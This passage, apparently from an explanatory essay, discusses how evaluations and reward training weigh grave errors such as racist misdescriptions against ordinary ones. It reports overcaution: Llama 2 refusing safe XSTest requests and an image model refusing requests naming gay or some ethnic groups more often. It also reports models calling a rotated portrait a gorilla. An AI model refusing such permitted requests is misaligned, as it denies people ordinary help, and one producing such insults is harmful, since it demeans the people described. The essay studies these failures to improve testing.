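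Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* reports that Google also blamed a website for a race-based AI Overview, although it promised to work on improvements. An insult copied from a web page still reaches the reader at the top of Google's results. A cost function should therefore apply to the finished answer, regardless of where its words came from.

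### A rotated portrait

A newer model can also make the gorilla error. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation*, a master's thesis, Mithila (2026) asked a small version of Google's Gemma-3 to describe photos at several angles. It correctly described an upright portrait as a very old man with deep wrinkles. When Mithila turned the picture 90 degrees, the model described "a very old proboscis monkey", and at 180 degrees it described a gorilla. One photograph does not show how common the error is. Mithila suggests that the model mistook wrinkles and strong shadows for an ape's features, but did not test this explanation.

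Blocking the word "gorilla", as Google did in its photo app, would not have been enough, because the model also described primate features and dark fur around the face, which convey the same insult. A filter would have to account for both the meaning of the description and the fact that the picture shows a person.

Mithila's scoring also shows how easily an evaluation can miss that some errors are much more serious than others. Each description gets a bias flag of 0 or 1. The tables flag the elderly man's portrait twice, for the monkey and the gorilla. They flag a young man's portrait four times, for descriptions such as "soft jawline" and "delicate features" that made him sound less masculine. The young man's portrait is therefore the worse failure by number of flags. If calling a person an ape has a cost of 1,000 and a mistaken hint about gender has a cost of 20, the total is 2,000 for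 the elderly man's portrait and 80 for the young man's.

Mithila later fine-tuned a different model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 24 examples that included rotated pictures, and reports that the model's descriptions then stayed consistent at every angle. It is unknown whether the same training would fix Gemma-3 or prevent errors unrelated to rotation.

### Learning from pairs of answers

A developer can account for the severity of errors while training a language model to give better answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers to the same request. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

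If *r<sub>w</sub>* is the score of the preferred answer and *r<sub>l</sub>* the score of the other, the standard loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores and 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher. The loss is the same whether people rejected the other answer for being wordy or for calling someone an ape, because the data record only which answer they preferred.

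The reward model can still learn something about how strongly people prefer an answer from how often they agree. The loss is lowest when the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first answer. If 60 percent prefer it, the gap is 0.4 points, and if 99 percent do, it is 4.6. But agreement is a poor measure of how serious an error is, for the same reason as in Kang and Mussmann's scoring formula.

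The score gaps are also far too small for grave errors. Suppose a change in training makes every answer 0.1 points better but adds one insult per 1,000 answers, each scoring 10 points lower than a harmless answer. The improvement raises the average score by 0.1 and the insults lower it by only 0.01, so training still favours the change. Insults would have to score more than 100 points lower to prevent this. Even a gap of 10 points means that people choose the harmless answer in all but about one of 22,000 comparisons, so comparisons could not reveal a gap of 100.

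Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, added a margin *m* for strength of preference:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

Annotators chose among four grades of preference, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". In the version with larger margins, the margin *m* ranged from 3 for the strongest preference to 0 for the weakest. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.13 to 1.31, and the lead must grow to 5 points to bring the loss back to 0.13. The larger margins raised the reward model's accuracy from 79.1 to 80.7 percent on pairs in the strongest grade but made almost no difference on pairs in the weakest.

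Once the preferred answer is well ahead, a margin of 3 has roughly the same effect as multiplying the loss by *e*³, or about 20. Like class weights, the margin matters less as the scores grow, although developers often train reward models for only one pass through the data. The grades also combine all reasons for a preference, so a useless answer and a racist one can both be graded "significantly worse" and get the same margin. A designer who wanted the margin to represent dignitary harm would have to ask raters about that harm separately.

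### A separate score for harm

Meta trained Llama 2 with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety score replaced the helpfulness score if the request belonged to a risky category or the safety score was below 0.15. This prevents a high helpfulness score from offsetting an unsafe answer, but only if the safety model detects that the answer is unsafe. At a cutoff of 0.15, the safety model detected 55 percent of the unsafe answers in Meta's test.

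Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) went further in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators judged which answer was more helpful and, as a separate question, which was more harmful. They also marked whether each answer was harmful at all. From these judgements the researchers trained a reward model *R* and a cost model *C*, whose score is above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. They then trained the language model to solve

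$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d$$

where *d* is the limit on average harm. The method multiplies the harm score by a number λ, which rises while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test requests had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 percent.

The limit applies to the average score, so harmless answers can offset a terrible one. If 999 answers score −1 and one racist answer scores 500, the average is about −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero. A cap on the share of gravely insulting answers would prevent this. The cost model also learns the size of its scores from comparisons, so a score of 500 is unlikely.

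### How laboratories grade severity

Some later datasets record severity directly. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) labels answers by 19 categories of harm, including insults and discrimination, and by three levels of severity. Like ratings, these levels do not give cost ratios.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure AI Content Safety, a service that screens text and images, rates hateful content on a scale from 0 to 7. By default, the filter for language models on Azure blocks content of medium or high severity and allows content of low severity. This scale suits slurs and threats, but the advice about being alone with an African contains neither, so a filter that read only the answer might give it a score of 0.

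OpenAI reported taking the severity of violations into account when training its GPT-5 models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, describes a training method that judges the model's answer instead of deciding from the request whether to refuse. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, and worse violations of OpenAI's policies get lower safety scores.

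This method grades severity, but its lowest reward is 0, so the worst possible violation gets the same reward as a harmless but useless answer. An answering style with a helpfulness score of 0.90 and a one-in-1,000 chance of a grave insult has an expected reward of 0.8991, so it beats a style that never insults anyone but has a helpfulness score of 0.89. To reverse that preference, the reward for an insult would have to be lower than about −9. The method was designed mainly for requests that could help someone cause damage, where a useless answer is acceptable.

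Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It lists factors Claude should weigh, including a harm's severity, probability and reversibility, and the number of people affected. Under the constitution, Claude should also maintain users' basic dignity by default, even if a company that builds a product on Claude instructs it to demean them. The constitution does not assign relative costs to an insult and an unhelpful answer, so the trade-off depends on training and on the model's judgement in each case.

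It suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and consider which response would be best for all of them. This fits the Google case well, because some people who write that they are alone with an Algerian may be frightened, while others may be on a first date or testing the software. A short question about the situation would serve most of them better than a warning.

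### Rubrics with negative points

An evaluation can grade each answer against a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should do or avoid. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) used this method in *HealthBench*, a test of 5,000 medical conversations. Doctors wrote the criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available.

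A similar rubric for "I'm alone with an African" might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks what is happening or whether the user feels unsafe | 5 |
| Explains how to get help in an emergency | 3 |
| Treats the person's origin as a sign of danger | −10 |

An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 8 ÷ 8 = 1. Google's answer would get 3 points for the emergency advice and lose 10 for the insult, scoring −7 ÷ 8, or about −0.88. The rubric penalizes the insult because someone wrote the third criterion. A grader using only the first two would have marked the answer incomplete but harmless.

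The scale also limits the penalty for an insult. Its minimum is −10 points, so an insult can count for at most ten times as much as a one-point omission. An answer that met all three criteria in the table would score −0.25 instead of 1, which would lower the average over 1,000 conversations by only 0.00125. A tester who wanted a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would need to allow −1,000 points or report insults separately.

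HealthBench also estimates the worst score among several answers to the same request. OpenAI's o3 scored about a third lower when judged by the worst of 16 answers. This measure can reveal unreliable behaviour that is not visible in an average, but it will usually miss very rare errors. If a model insults someone in one of every 1,000 answers, a set of 16 has only a 1.6 percent chance of containing an insult.

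### Penalties for wrong answers

A language model can always abstain by saying that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so on those nine a model that guesses always scores at least as well as one that abstains.

One proposal is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*k* for a wrong answer, and to state the penalty in the instructions. The threshold formula for two labels then applies with *k* in place of *R*, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above *k*/(*k* + 1).

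| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Like Chow's original rule, a single penalty treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose someone asks what a photo shows, and the model's best estimate is 98 percent gorilla, 1.9 percent chimpanzee and 0.1 percent person. With a penalty of 1 for any mistake, answering "gorilla" has an expected score of 0.96. If the penalty is 1 for an ordinary error and 1,000 for a grave one, the expected score is

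$$0.98 - 0.019 - 0.001 \times 1{,}000 = -0.039$$

so the model should say that it isn't sure. Raising the penalty to 1,000 for every mistake would also protect people, but the model would then decline to answer almost any question about animals.

No widely used benchmark appears to give insults their own weight. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025), a safety test from the industry body MLCommons, comes closer than most because hate is one of its 12 hazard categories. However, it counts each answer that violates its rules once, however severe the violation. A system earns the top grade if fewer than 0.1 percent of its answers are violations. Publishing the number of grave insults next to the grade would not require agreement on how to weight them.

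### When a model avoids the subject

A designer who assigns a very high cost to insults may get a model that avoids discussing certain groups. Suppose an insult costs 1,000 and a refusal costs 0.3. If a typical request has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing an insult, answering has an expected cost of 0.1, so the model answers. If a request that mentions gay people has a one-in-1,000 chance, answering has an expected cost of 1, so the model refuses. It would then write a wedding toast for a bride and groom but refuse to write one for two grooms.

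Such a refusal can itself demean the person, because it treats an ordinary fact about them as unfit to mention. If the designer accounts for this by giving the refusal a cost of 5, the model writes the toast.

Filtering can cause the same problem before training begins. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web text whose makers discarded every page containing a word on a blocklist. The filter removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations such as "gay" and "lesbian", including some that were neither offensive nor sexual. A model trained on what remains has fewer examples of people in these groups writing about ordinary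 life.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured refusals directly with *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Some use violent words innocently, for example to ask how to kill a computer process, and others name real groups in nonsensical questions about discrimination. With its original instructions, Llama 2 completely refused 38 percent of the safe requests and partly refused another 21.6 percent. These figures cover all kinds of request to a 2023 model, so they do not measure how often current models refuse to mention a group.

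*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) provides more recent figures, although for a less innocent task. The researchers asked two image models to make 1,002 computer-generated faces look Hispanic, Asian, Black or White and either gay or straight, which gave 8,016 requests per model. After up to five attempts at each request, OpenAI's model still refused 24 percent of them, while Google's refused only five requests. OpenAI's model refused requests with the word "gay" more often than those with "straight", and requests for Asian and Hispanic identities more often than those for Black and White ones. It also sometimes complied when the researchers repeated a request it had refused.

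Refusing to make a face "look gay" is defensible because any such picture relies on a stereotype. Consistent with this, classifiers could tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones with 83 to 88 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But making a face "look straight" relies on a stereotype too. A model that refuses only the "gay" request implies that being gay is more shameful to depict, while a model that accepts both requests produces the stereotype. Both models nearly always refused to say which of two people was more likely to be gay, even though they were often willing to draw the stereotype.

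Equal treatment is not always the right remedy. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently, such as when a law or religious custom applies to only one of them. Models that did very well on existing fairness tests did much worse on these questions, and instructions to avoid bias could lower their scores further. An answer about what to serve a Muslim guest needs to take religion into account, but a user's mention of being alone with a Muslim is no reason for a warning.

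A tester can detect both failures by writing matched requests that differ only in the group they name, then reporting for each group how often the model insults it and how often the model refuses or changes the subject. The requests should include toasts, recipes and travel plans as well as questions about danger.
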